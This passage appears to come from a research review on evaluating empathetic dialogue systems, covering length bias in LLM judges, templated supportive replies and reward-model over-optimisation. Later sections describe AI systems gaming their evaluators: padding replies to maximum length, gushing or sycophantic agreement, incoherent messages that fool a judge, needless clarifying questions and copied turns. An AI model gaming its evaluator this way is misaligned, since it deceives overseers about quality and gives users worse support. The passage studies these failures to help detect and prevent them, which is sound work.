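Much of the early evidence predates 2025 and involves models that few teams would now use as judges. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human evaluations of answers to questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. GPT-4 judged the same answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people had a slightly stronger preference for length. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, which Watts and colleagues think may be because very long answers contained gibberish.

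In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference for long replies in empathetic conversation. They trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, to respond to people describing emotional experiences. The raters all had an education in psychology or social work, yet they strongly preferred the untrained version, whose replies averaged 152 characters compared with 63 for the trained model. Some of the longer replies may have been better, however.

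Newer work shows that length bias varies widely between judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed piece of harmless filler to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, but about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias can also change direction. Three of its judges favoured expanded answers, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12).

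More reassuringly, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges on MT-Bench, although it warns against assuming the same for other rubrics and tasks. This is compatible with the surface-only predictor's 67.4%, which concerns the human votes rather than the judges. The language of a conversation may also matter, as *BabelJudge* (2026) found that susceptibility to verbosity rose from 0.075 in English to 0.250 in Hindi.

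These studies define length bias differently, so their figures can't be ranked against one another. None of them tested supportive dialogue. A team should measure length bias in its own judge with its own rubric, and repeat the test when it switches to a new version of the judge.

Length alone doesn't explain recent human ratings of supportive messages. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had 500 people rate replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote the rest. The raters didn't know who or what had written each reply.

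| Writer | Average words | Perceived empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

Llama's replies were over a third shorter than the human ones but scored 0.43 higher, so length can't explain why raters scored these models above people. Raters may well still prefer the longer of two replies from the same writer.

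### Comparing replies at equal length

When a new system does write longer replies, a team can estimate how it would fare without that advantage. The usual tool is logistic regression, which predicts the outcome of each comparison from one or more measured features. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% win rate has log-odds of 0, and higher win rates have positive log-odds. The model is

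log-odds that the new system wins = a + b × (extra words in its reply)

The team fits *a* and *b* to many comparisons, where *b* is the advantage from each extra word and *a* is the advantage when both replies are the same length.

Suppose a new system wins 62% of comparisons, its replies are 60 words longer, and the fitted *b* is 0.006. The adjustment takes four steps:

1. The log-odds of a 62% win rate are ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.
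2. The extra words account for 60 × 0.006, or 0.36.
3. Subtracting leaves 0.49 − 0.36, or 0.13.
4. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^−0.13), or about 53%.

Most of the lead has gone, and what remains is much harder to confirm. A study needs about 136 pairs to detect a true preference of 62% but almost 2,200 to detect one of 53%, according to the formula from Lee that gave the sample sizes for CCN. In practice, the study would need even more pairs because *b* is an estimate.

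The result depends a great deal on *b*:

| Advantage per extra word (log-odds) | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 59% |
| 0.004 | 56% |
| 0.006 | 53% |
| 0.008 | 50% |
| 0.010 | 47% |

Values in this range are realistic. For GPT-4, Watts and colleagues found a 60% win rate for answers that were 40 to 100 words longer, which corresponds to 0.004 to 0.010 per word if length explains the whole preference. At equal length, the new system in the example is still ahead with the lower value but behind with the higher one. A team that publishes an adjusted win rate should therefore also publish its uncertainty.

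Estimating *b* also requires the difference in length to vary from pair to pair. If the new system's reply is exactly 60 words longer in every pair, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the system. In some pairs, the replies need to be about the same length, or the new system's reply needs to be shorter. Sampling several replies per message from each system should provide enough variation.

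The formula also gives every extra word the same weight. Watts and colleagues found that the preference for length stayed level between 40 and 100 extra words and then declined, which suggests that a curve would fit better than a straight line when the difference in length is large.

### When the extra words are the support

The main objection to this adjustment is that extra words may provide real support. A longer reply might include a question about whether the person is safe tonight or the number of a crisis line. Raters would rightly prefer it, which would raise *b*. The regression would then subtract the benefit of those words as if they were padding, so the adjusted win rate can understate a real gain.

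A message's length can be part of what comforts someone. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people may take a longer message as a sign of effort or concern. That effect is part of the real gain if the goal is for people to feel comforted, but it counts for less if the goal is content that a trained rater would judge to be better.

The unadjusted 62% is worth reporting alongside the adjusted figure because it applies to the replies as people would receive them. Three further checks can help explain the difference.

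One way to control for length is to generate replies of similar length. Sotolar and colleagues added a version of the untrained Zephyr model with instructions to write shorter messages and a cap on its output, which reduced its average reply from 152 characters to 75. Raters had overwhelmingly preferred the untrained model at its natural length, but the trained model did at least as well as the shortened version on most dimensions of empathy.

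Shortening the replies also had a large effect on an automatic measure. Sotolar and colleagues used a metric of how much the level of empathy in a model's replies differs from that in the original human replies, so lower scores are better. The untrained model scored 1.055, the same model with shortened replies 0.786, and the fully trained model 0.701. Shortening alone therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement. The human replies averaged only 65 characters, which probably explains why the long replies that raters liked scored worse on this metric.

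Forcing a system to be brief may remove the sentences that made it useful, so it is fairer to also ask the old system to write 60 more words. If it then scores as well as the new system, length was enough to produce the gain, but if it still scores lower, the new system must be using its words better.

In trimming, someone removes the sentences that seem to add nothing from an existing reply, and the judge scores the shorter version. If the score falls, the judge was probably rewarding filler. *Judging the Judges* used a similar contrast, testing judges on answers padded with filler and on complete answers paired with truncated ones. All the judges favored the complete answers, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. This is weak evidence of good judgment for three of them, because they also preferred the padded answers and may choose whatever is longer. Claude and GPT-4o favored the longer answer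 only when it added content.

The most informative check is to look at what the extra words do. Gueorguieva and colleagues distinguish ten tactics in empathic messages, including validating a feeling, paraphrasing, asking a question and giving advice. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label sentences with these tactics. A team could use such labels to see whether 60 extra words usually contain a useful question or a third round of validation. This check is especially useful after training on an evaluator's scores, because that training can itself make replies longer. It can also reveal changes that length doesn't explain. In the study by Chi and colleagues, for example, the friend persona's extra endorsement grew after adjustment for length.

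### A template that raters like

Gueorguieva and colleagues used the same ten tactics to measure how alike model replies are. They wrote each reply as a sequence of letters, one for each tactic in order, and searched for patterns that matched as many replies as possible while covering as much of each one as they could.

The best pattern starts with an optional expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". Paraphrasing and validation follow in any order, sometimes followed by a few words of encouragement or another expression of feeling. The rest alternates between practical passages, which offer advice and information, and comforting ones. Among the replies that people had rated for empathy, this pattern matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the human ones.

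A pattern will naturally fit the data researchers used to find it, so Gueorguieva and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new posts with newer models. It matched 60% to 83% of the model replies, compared with 6% of popular Reddit comments on the same posts. In the model replies it matched, it covered 81% to 91% of the tactics on average.

The models can still send different messages to different people, because the template leaves the wording open and the paraphrasing refers to what the person wrote. The template also allows seven of the ten tactics and any number of repeats within each passage. It leaves out asking questions, offering personal help and talking about one's own experience. People talked about their own experience in 68% of the Reddit comments, which accounts for much of the contrast between them and the models. A chatbot has good reason to avoid this tactic, because it would have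 to make up experiences such as a divorce.

The models and the psychology graduates also had different instructions, which could explain some of the difference in variety. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked the models to act as peer supporters and write 100 to 150 words, while they asked the graduates to write as a close friend would, at any length.

### A rewarded pattern or good practice

One possible explanation for the high empathy ratings is that raters simply like this pattern. The three models' replies had nearly the same structure and nearly the same average rating, between 4.14 and 4.20, so raters may have been rewarding the structure. Each rater read only four to eight replies and had little chance to tire of it. An evaluator trained on such ratings could learn to reward the pattern itself, and a system could then raise its score by following the pattern more closely, even when it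 suited the person badly.

Gueorguieva and colleagues see a related danger in models that treat every situation the same way. The posts they studied covered problems as different as work, travel and romantic relationships, so a model that does this must be ignoring some of what makes each one different. They think validating people by default may also help explain sycophancy.

The other explanation is that the template recurs because it is good practice. Showing that you have understood a problem before offering advice is sensible in most conversations. A skilled crisis-line worker may open nearly every call the same way, and no caller is worse off because the previous one heard something similar. The template was much more common among the psychology graduates (40%) than among Reddit commenters (6%), which is what we would expect if training teaches it. That comparison is suggestive at best,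 because the two groups had different tasks and a few of the graduates may have had help from AI.

The template does skip an important part of good practice, which is asking about the problem. Clara Hill's model of helping, on which Madani and Srihari based their rubric, starts with exploring the problem. The language models asked a question in only about 1% to 11% of replies in the rated set, and they usually went straight from a paraphrase to advice. A reader who sees only one exchange may not notice that the question is missing, but the person with the problem could end up with advice that doesn't fit.

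Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the template without endorsing it, and their study wasn't designed to find the most effective way to respond. Edited replies could separate the two explanations better than more ratings of the same kind. If the personal details are removed from a templated reply but its structure is kept, its rating should fall considerably if people value understanding, but hardly at all if they reward the pattern. A second test would be to reorder a good reply so that it breaks the template. If the content is the same and the new order still reads naturally, a large drop in the rating would suggest that raters like the familiar sequence for its own sake.

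I suspect both explanations are partly right. The template seems a reasonable default for a first reply to a stranger, which is the only situation these ratings cover. Its weaknesses should show up when the same person hears it again.

### Hearing the same comfort again

In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied how empathy from GPT-4o holds up over a longer conversation. Their 82 participants, all young adults in Korea, took turns with the chatbot answering 33 increasingly personal questions in three stages of about 15 minutes each. Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot after each stage, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

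The first 29 participants talked to GPT-4o without any special correction of its replies. Many found its validation hollow. One said it picked out keywords and returned "generic, surface-level empathy statements", and noticed that nearly every reply ended by asking whether to move on to the next question. A single reply of this kind contained the usual signs of empathy, but participants noticed the problem when they got the same validation whatever they said.

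Even so, their sense of closeness rose at every stage. Hong and colleagues attribute this to sharing personal things over time, which can build closeness even when the responses are poor. A rising user rating during a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot's empathy is working.

For the other 53 participants, the model criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it. Its instructions were to use more casual language and to show empathy only where the person's concern fitted the personality the researchers had given the chatbot. After the first stage, closeness averaged 2.87 on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.26 for the original version. By the third stage, the difference was no longer statistically reliable, so a test that ended after the first stage would have shown only the early gain.

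By then some people had started complaining that the chatbot was too positive or too agreeable. This was most common when the chatbot's personality matched the participant's own. In that group, 10 of 16 people made this complaint about the rewritten replies, compared with 1 of 13 about the original ones. One participant called the chatbot "almost too inhumanly positive". The rewriting had removed the formal phrases but increased the amount of agreement. Human annotators also found agreement more often in a sample of the rewritten replies than in the original ones (70% compared with 44%).

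The evidence that the early advantage faded is weaker than the evidence for the complaints. The estimated difference in closeness fell from 0.53 standard deviations to 0.22, but the 95% interval for the later figure runs from −0.23 to 0.68, which means much of the advantage could have remained. Different participants used each version, and the rewriting prompt changed several things at once. Getting acquainted with a chatbot also differs from seeking help from one.

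Hong and colleagues then checked whether Sharma and colleagues' empathy classifier could detect the problem. They compared 20 participants who had found the empathy hollow, excessive or unconditional with 9 who had found it well judged. None of the classifier's scores differed reliably between the two groups. That fits the idea that scoring replies one by one misses what people object to over a whole conversation. But with only 29 people, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, and the classifier scored English translations of Korean conversations.

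Zhan and colleagues measured repetition in 322 emotional-support conversations between people and older models, such as GPT-4. The models repeated a tactic in the next turn 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. Models and human supporters scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, because a model can give advice twice in a row without repeating what it said.

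Length also explains part of this difference. The human supporters' turns averaged 21 words and about two of the ten tactics. Replies written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for the same conversations averaged 70 words and 4.5 tactics. Consecutive replies that each use almost half of the tactics will overlap a good deal, even if the tactics are chosen at random. But the older models also seem to repeat tactics out of habit. In their conversations, a tactic was far more likely to appear if the previous turn had contained it, while for human supporters this made little difference.

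The repetition may drive users away. Zhan and colleagues found that people were less willing to talk to the model again when it repeated its tactics more, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation is modest, and something else could explain it. For example, a difficult problem could lead the model to give the same advice each time and also leave the person dissatisfied.

A team can add repetition to its paired tests by comparing two versions of a whole conversation instead of two versions of one reply. For example, it could replace the validation in the fourth reply with a close paraphrase of the validation in the first and leave the rest unchanged. If human raters agree that the edited conversation is worse, its score should be lower. A judge that receives only the latest reply can't detect the repetition, however well its scores match expert ratings of single messages.

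## Why an evaluator can fail once a system is optimised against it

Tests with edited replies can reveal only the errors that somebody thought to look for. Even if an evaluator passes every such test and agrees well with human raters, a team can't conclude from a new system's higher score that people would find it better. The team measured agreement on ordinary replies, then used the evaluator to find or produce unusual ones.

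The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a system towards replies that were rare in the evaluator's training data and whose scores can depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. Such replies will usually be just as rare in the sample a team uses to check the evaluator. But scores can also rise faster than quality under very mild optimisation, even with an unbiased evaluator.

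### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a system drafts n replies to one message and keeps the one with the highest score. Each draft has a quality Q and an evaluator error E, and its score is S = Q + E. Assume that Q and E are independent, that both follow bell curves, and that the errors average zero. The effect of selection then takes three steps to work out:

1. The highest of five values from a bell curve is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score gain from best-of-5 selection is 1.163 × √(variance of Q + variance of E).
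2. A high score comes partly from high quality and partly from a lucky error, in proportion to their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula: if a reply scores s points above average, its expected quality is above average by s × variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of E).
3. That fraction equals r², where r is the correlation between score and quality among replies to the same message. The covariance of S and Q is just the variance of Q, because E is independent of Q, so r = variance of Q / √(variance of Q × variance of S). Squaring gives the fraction in step 2.

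The result is

real gain = r² × score gain

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the score rises by 1.163 × √2, or 1.64. Half of that rise, 0.82, is an improvement in quality, and the other half is a change in evaluator error. The evaluator was right on average before selection, but it overrates the selected replies.

The figures below are for best-of-5 selection, in standard deviations of quality.

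| Correlation between score and quality | Score gain | Real gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.05 | 81% |
| 0.71 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 3.88 | 0.35 | 9% |

When a system is optimised against a less accurate evaluator, its score rises more but its dialogue improves less, because noisier scores lead optimisation to select more responses that scored well by chance. A team that compared two evaluators by how much its system's score rose on each would therefore tend to pick the worse one.

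CCN keeps the highest-scoring of five drafts, so the rule gives a rough idea of how much of the score gain from selection could be real. If CCN's utility score correlated with quality at 0.7 among the drafts, about half of the gain would be real, and at 0.5, about a quarter. The developers have not published this correlation.

### Agreement on replies to the same message

This rule uses the correlation among replies to the same message, but most published correlations aren't limited to such replies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found correlations between LLM judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69, counting both ordinary and rank correlations. Squaring the median gives 48%, but that may be too high for selecting among replies to the same message, where correlations can be much lower.

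Some messages are harder to answer than others. A judge might rightly give low scores to every reply to a message about a bereavement and high scores to every reply to one about a missed train. These scores would raise the judge's overall correlation with human ratings, but they wouldn't help in choosing among five replies to the bereaved person.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on general chatbot prompts, with four replies to each. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement that a judge achieves, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best reply. Five judges scored the replies to about 500 prompts:

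| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The bell-curve model fits these results well. Under this model, choosing the best of five responses with a perfect evaluator would raise quality by 1.163 standard deviations. An imperfect evaluator would achieve a fraction r of that gain, where r is its correlation with quality within a prompt. Recovery should therefore equal r, and it is within six percentage points of r for all five judges. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower one within prompts, so ranking judges by overall correlation can give a different order from ranking them by within-prompt correlation.

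Unlike recovery, the r² rule depends on the units of the score. It assumes that one extra point of quality adds one point to the score on average. In Landesberg's main test, with GPT-5 as the judge, an extra point of quality added only 0.18 points. A judge that compresses its scores like this will also show a smaller score gain, so a team should check this slope before applying the rule.

The replies in these tests mostly came from different models or from differently instructed versions of one model. A system that chooses among its own drafts has a harder task because the drafts are more alike. If the spread in quality halves while the errors stay the same size, an r² of 0.50 falls to 0.20. In Zhu's simulation of a judge with a constant error rate, a standard reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg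 had one model write all four replies. The judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible improvement and found the best reply 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Coarse scores make this worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the pairs it scored were tied. When it compared two replies directly instead, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. That advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four replies per prompt, so direct comparison is worth trying but may not help.

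### When a rare bad reply wins

In the bell-curve model, selection can waste effort but never lowers quality. The real share of the gain in score stays the same however many drafts the system writes, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues point this out and conclude that something else must cause any fall in quality.

One possibility is a rare kind of reply that the evaluator badly overrates. Imagine a system that writes three kinds of reply, with quality and score both on a 5-point scale:

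| Kind of reply | Share of drafts | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Good | 19% | 4 | 4 |
| Gushing | 1% | 1 | 5 |

This evaluator gives exactly the right score to 99% of drafts, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.88. A team that checked it on 100 random replies would have a 37% chance of not seeing a single gushing one. Best-of-n selection then has the following effect:

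| Drafts | Average score | Average quality | Gushing reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.37 | 1% |
| 5 | 3.39 | 3.20 | 5% |
| 13 | 4.01 | 3.52 | 12% |
| 100 | 4.63 | 2.10 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 1.00 | almost 100% |

As the number of drafts increases to 13, choosing the highest-scoring one mostly replaces plain replies with good ones. Beyond 13, it mostly replaces good replies with gushing ones, and with 100 drafts the person would be better off with no selection. The score keeps rising throughout. Over-optimisation means pushing a score past the point where quality stalls or falls.

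*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a similar calculation with five possible outputs. Average quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, peaks near 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. When Wahi moves the largest error to an output that is already common, quality falls from the first step. An evaluator's errors on common outputs can therefore do damage too, although a team is much more likely to notice them.

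A constant error does not affect selection or comparisons between systems, because it leaves the order of the replies unchanged. An evaluator can also be more lenient with some messages than others without causing harm, provided that it treats all replies to the same message alike. More generally, optimisation helps as long as higher-scoring replies are still better among the replies it is currently choosing between. In the example, this is true between scores of 2 and 4 but not between 4 and 5. Wahi summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can also rise steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on where the errors occur.

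Training can produce replies that selection would almost never find. If one draft in a million is gushing, picking the highest-scoring of five drafts will almost never yield one. Training can still produce gushing replies gradually if slightly warmer replies score slightly higher. Each round makes the warmer replies more common, and some of the next batch are warmer still.

Over-optimisation can also happen without any training. Many teams improve a system by rewriting its instructions and keeping the version that scores best. Wahi describes a system that identified defects and explained its findings to a judge. Automatically revising the system's prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting vocabulary that the judge was more likely to accept, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

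### The over-optimisation curve

Other researchers had already seen quality suffer when a system was optimised against an evaluator, but Gao and colleagues worked out formulas for how quality rises and falls. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the replies had really improved.

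They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the system's replies have moved from those of the original system. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n and equals at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, choosing from five drafts gives a d of 0.90 and choosing from 1,000 gives 2.43. The real gain followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n selection: real gain = d(α − βd)

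reinforcement learning: real gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the evaluator's errors offset that improvement. Under best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

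They think ordinary selection noise mainly lowers α, while β comes mostly from replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer is always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, so a team can't expect a more capable dialogue model to make up for a weak evaluator.

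The experiment's main limitation is that it used a large reward model in place of people. That model has errors of its own, which the experiment could not detect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that real training has a second gap, between the ratings and what people actually want, in addition to the one they measured.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train a system directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the system can still learn a pattern from the preferences and take it too far. The developers of CCN used a method of this general kind for their preference-optimised version.

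The second change concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of human choices can support. They found that

real gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. They tested the formula with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

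Because the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 35%. For supportive dialogue, where qualified raters are scarce, collecting more of the same preferences is an expensive way to make heavy optimisation safe. But the preferences again came from a model rather than people, so the formula describes how well one model can learn another's preferences.

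### An accurate reward model that training exploited

The clearest example from supportive dialogue is *Echo-N1*, which trained the open model Qwen3-32B to be an empathetic companion. It built two reward models for empathy from the same preference data. The scalar model, WorldPM-72B, reads a reply and outputs a number. The generative model writes out its reasoning about what the person needs, then decides which of two replies is better.

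| | Scalar model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy when another model wrote the replies | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| Result in reinforcement learning | Replies grew to the maximum length | Reward rose steadily |

The scalar model was more accurate on both tests, so any team choosing by test accuracy would have picked it. The comparison is a little unfair to the generative model, which had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. But when the developers trained the dialogue model on the scalar model's scores, the replies grew within a few steps until they reached the length limit, whatever their content. This happened with both training algorithms they tried.

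The developers trace the problem to how they built the preference data. The preferred replies were high-scoring ones that a language model had written and often polished, and they were usually longer than the rejected ones. The developers checked by hand and found that the longer replies were often better too. The scalar model learned this link between length and quality, and because the test pairs had the same link, it chose the right reply in nearly all of them. There was no pair with a good reply of ordinary length and a rambling one several times longer.

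A simple check before training could have revealed a problem. If a program that always picks the longer reply had scored, say, 90% on the same test, a result of 98% would have been much less reassuring. The developers don't report what such a program would score.

The training records show that the exploit developed in two stages. At first, the model's word choice became more random as it tried different kinds of reply, and both reward and length rose. Then the model settled on long replies, its word choice became less random, and the reward approached its maximum. The generative model's run also began with exploration, but its reward rose steadily, without a sudden jump.

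The developers' experiment can't establish their conclusion that generative evaluators are safer, because the two runs differed in other ways. The generative model compared each reply with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, and the developers added a second reward for sounding human. That second reward alone could have prevented the exploit, since people don't send messages of the maximum length. When the developers gave the scalar model reference answers and all-or-nothing rewards, the system being trained still exploited it, though later. So those two features can't explain the whole difference, but the reward for sounding human might.

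A steady rise in reward is also weak evidence of improvement, because the gushing replies in the earlier example would produce one too. The developers had other evidence of a real gain. For example, the optimised model succeeded in 14 of 30 conversations with a simulated user, while the original model had no successes. But this doesn't show which feature of the evaluator caused the gain.

### A judge that ignored the conversation

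To reward the dialogue model for sounding human, the developers first used general language models to judge whether a person or a machine had written a message. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the dialogue model produced strange messages that the judge labelled as human-written. The developers collected these as a test set of "hard negatives", examples that a person would easily recognise as machine-written but a judge gets wrong.

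They then trained two judges of their own. One saw only the message and the other also saw the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on test set | Accuracy on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Message and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |

The judge that was given only the message failed badly in training, although it was clearly the better choice on these figures. It was slightly ahead on ordinary examples and far ahead on the exploits that had defeated earlier judges. In training, the dialogue model learned to write messages that sounded natural but didn't follow logically from the conversation, which the judge couldn't detect without the conversation itself. The developers found only the other judge, with its 31.3%, usable.

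This result is even more awkward than the one for empathy, because testing on known exploits is a sensible precaution. But the hard negatives came from attacks on a different judge. A high score on them showed that the new judge resisted those attacks, but training could still produce others. The set also seems to have been small, since most of the published percentages fit a set of exactly 32 examples.

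The case for including the conversation is mainly logical, since whether a reply makes sense depends on what came before. Some of the developers' training examples were human conversations in which a model had written the last reply. In others, the developers swapped the user's final message with one from a different conversation, so that a fluent reply no longer fitted. They describe an improvement in training but give no coherence ratings for the two judges, so its size is unknown.

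### Exploits in everyday dialogue

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, provide the best catalogue of the ways a dialogue model learns to exploit a judge. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write what a person would say next in everyday conversations, not emotional support. Another copy of the same model compared each reply with what the person had said and scored it for similar meaning and completeness, up to a total of 2.

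The score rose throughout training, reaching about 1.4. When the model could write out its thoughts before replying, it reached about 1.8. Human annotators then chose between the model's replies and the real ones without knowing which was which:

| Model | Win rate against real human replies |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's scores | 0% |
| Trained on the judge's scores, with written thoughts | 0% |
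| Trained to imitate the human replies | 47.3% |
| Trained to imitate, with written thoughts | 49.8% |

The evaluation covered 100 replies per model, so a result of zero leaves little doubt that training on the judge made the replies worse. Gandhi and colleagues also found that the judge-trained models assigned real human replies a much lower probability than the original model did, especially the version with written thoughts. This is weaker evidence of harm, because reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of replies, which lowers the probability of almost any particular sentence.

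The models had found several ways to raise the score:

- writing extremely long replies
- repeating back details of the conversation to confirm them
- asking clarifying questions that nobody needed
- offering several alternative replies at once, with some in parentheses
- copying recent turns of the conversation word for word

Most of these behaviors make sense as ways to score well with a judge that rewards completeness, since a reply that covers every possibility is more likely to include what the person really said. Two of them would be especially hard to catch in supportive dialogue, because good supporters also confirm what someone has said and ask about it. A count of such behaviors would rise whether the system was learning to listen or learning to raise its score.

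Gandhi and colleagues had checked their judging method beforehand. On 50 examples, Claude Opus 4.5 correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 for both qualities, and the small judge correlated with Claude at above 0.5 on 100 examples. They chose the small judge because it was much cheaper. But if both correlations were exactly 0.5, the small judge's correlation with human ratings could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Even if that correlation were also 0.5, only a quarter of a gain from selection would be real, by the r² rule.

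All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, probably partly because a stronger judge can detect repetition and padding. But Gandhi and colleagues never trained a model against Claude. The exploits were fitted to the small judge's weaknesses, so some would have failed on any other judge. Testing how vulnerable Claude is would require training a model against it and then asking people about the replies.

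### What the remedies change

*Echo-N1* tested several remedies separately and found that reference answers helped somewhat. With the scalar model's raw score as the reward, the exploit appeared after about 3,000 training samples. It appeared after about 4,000 when the reward was instead the estimated chance that the reply was better than a good reference answer. The developers argue that a solid reference forces the model to produce something better than a decent reply, but this is true only if the evaluator correctly identifies the better reply. An evaluator that favors length will still rate a rambling reply above the reference. Training also exploited the judge used by Gandhi and colleagues, even though it always had a real human reply for comparison.

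Binary rewards also delayed the exploit. A continuous reward still increases when the estimated chance of beating the reference rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so training continues to encourage padding. With a binary reward, a reply gets a 1 once it is estimated to be more likely than not to beat the reference, and further padding doesn't increase the reward. The mistake remains, though, because a padded reply that shouldn't beat the reference still gets a 1.

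When training its generative judge, *Echo-N1* multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the quality of the reasoning behind it, so a correct guess with poor reasoning earned little. As training continued, performance on validation examples kept improving with this process term but got worse without it. This is good evidence that the term produces a more accurate judge. But the experiment took place before the judge had scored any of the dialogue model's replies, so it doesn't show that a judge trained this way is harder to exploit, and the scalar model's case shows that an accurate evaluator can still be exploited.

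A length penalty addresses only one exploit. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, and the model found new tricks. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is also the easiest exploit to see. Developers will notice the same day if a companion chatbot's replies suddenly reach the maximum length, but tracking reply length won't show them that it is gradually learning to agree with people's accounts of their friends' motives.

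Another common remedy, a KL penalty, lowers the reward as the system moves away from its original behavior, a distance measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. The system ended training closer to its original behavior, but its replies were no better than those from an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

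Stopping early still helps, as does anything that delays an exploit, but only if the team knows when to stop. The team can't tell this from the score. In the example with gushing replies, quality peaks at 13 drafts, where the score is about 4 and still rising. The team therefore needs to measure quality some other way at intervals during training.

Fresh human ratings address the original gap most directly. The team periodically collects ratings of the system's current replies and retrains the evaluator on them, instead of relying on one that learned from ordinary replies. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times over the same total distance would add βd ln k to the real gain, if α and β stay constant across rounds. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. They didn't test this, and by the same calculation retraining doesn't reduce ordinary selection noise, which affects α.

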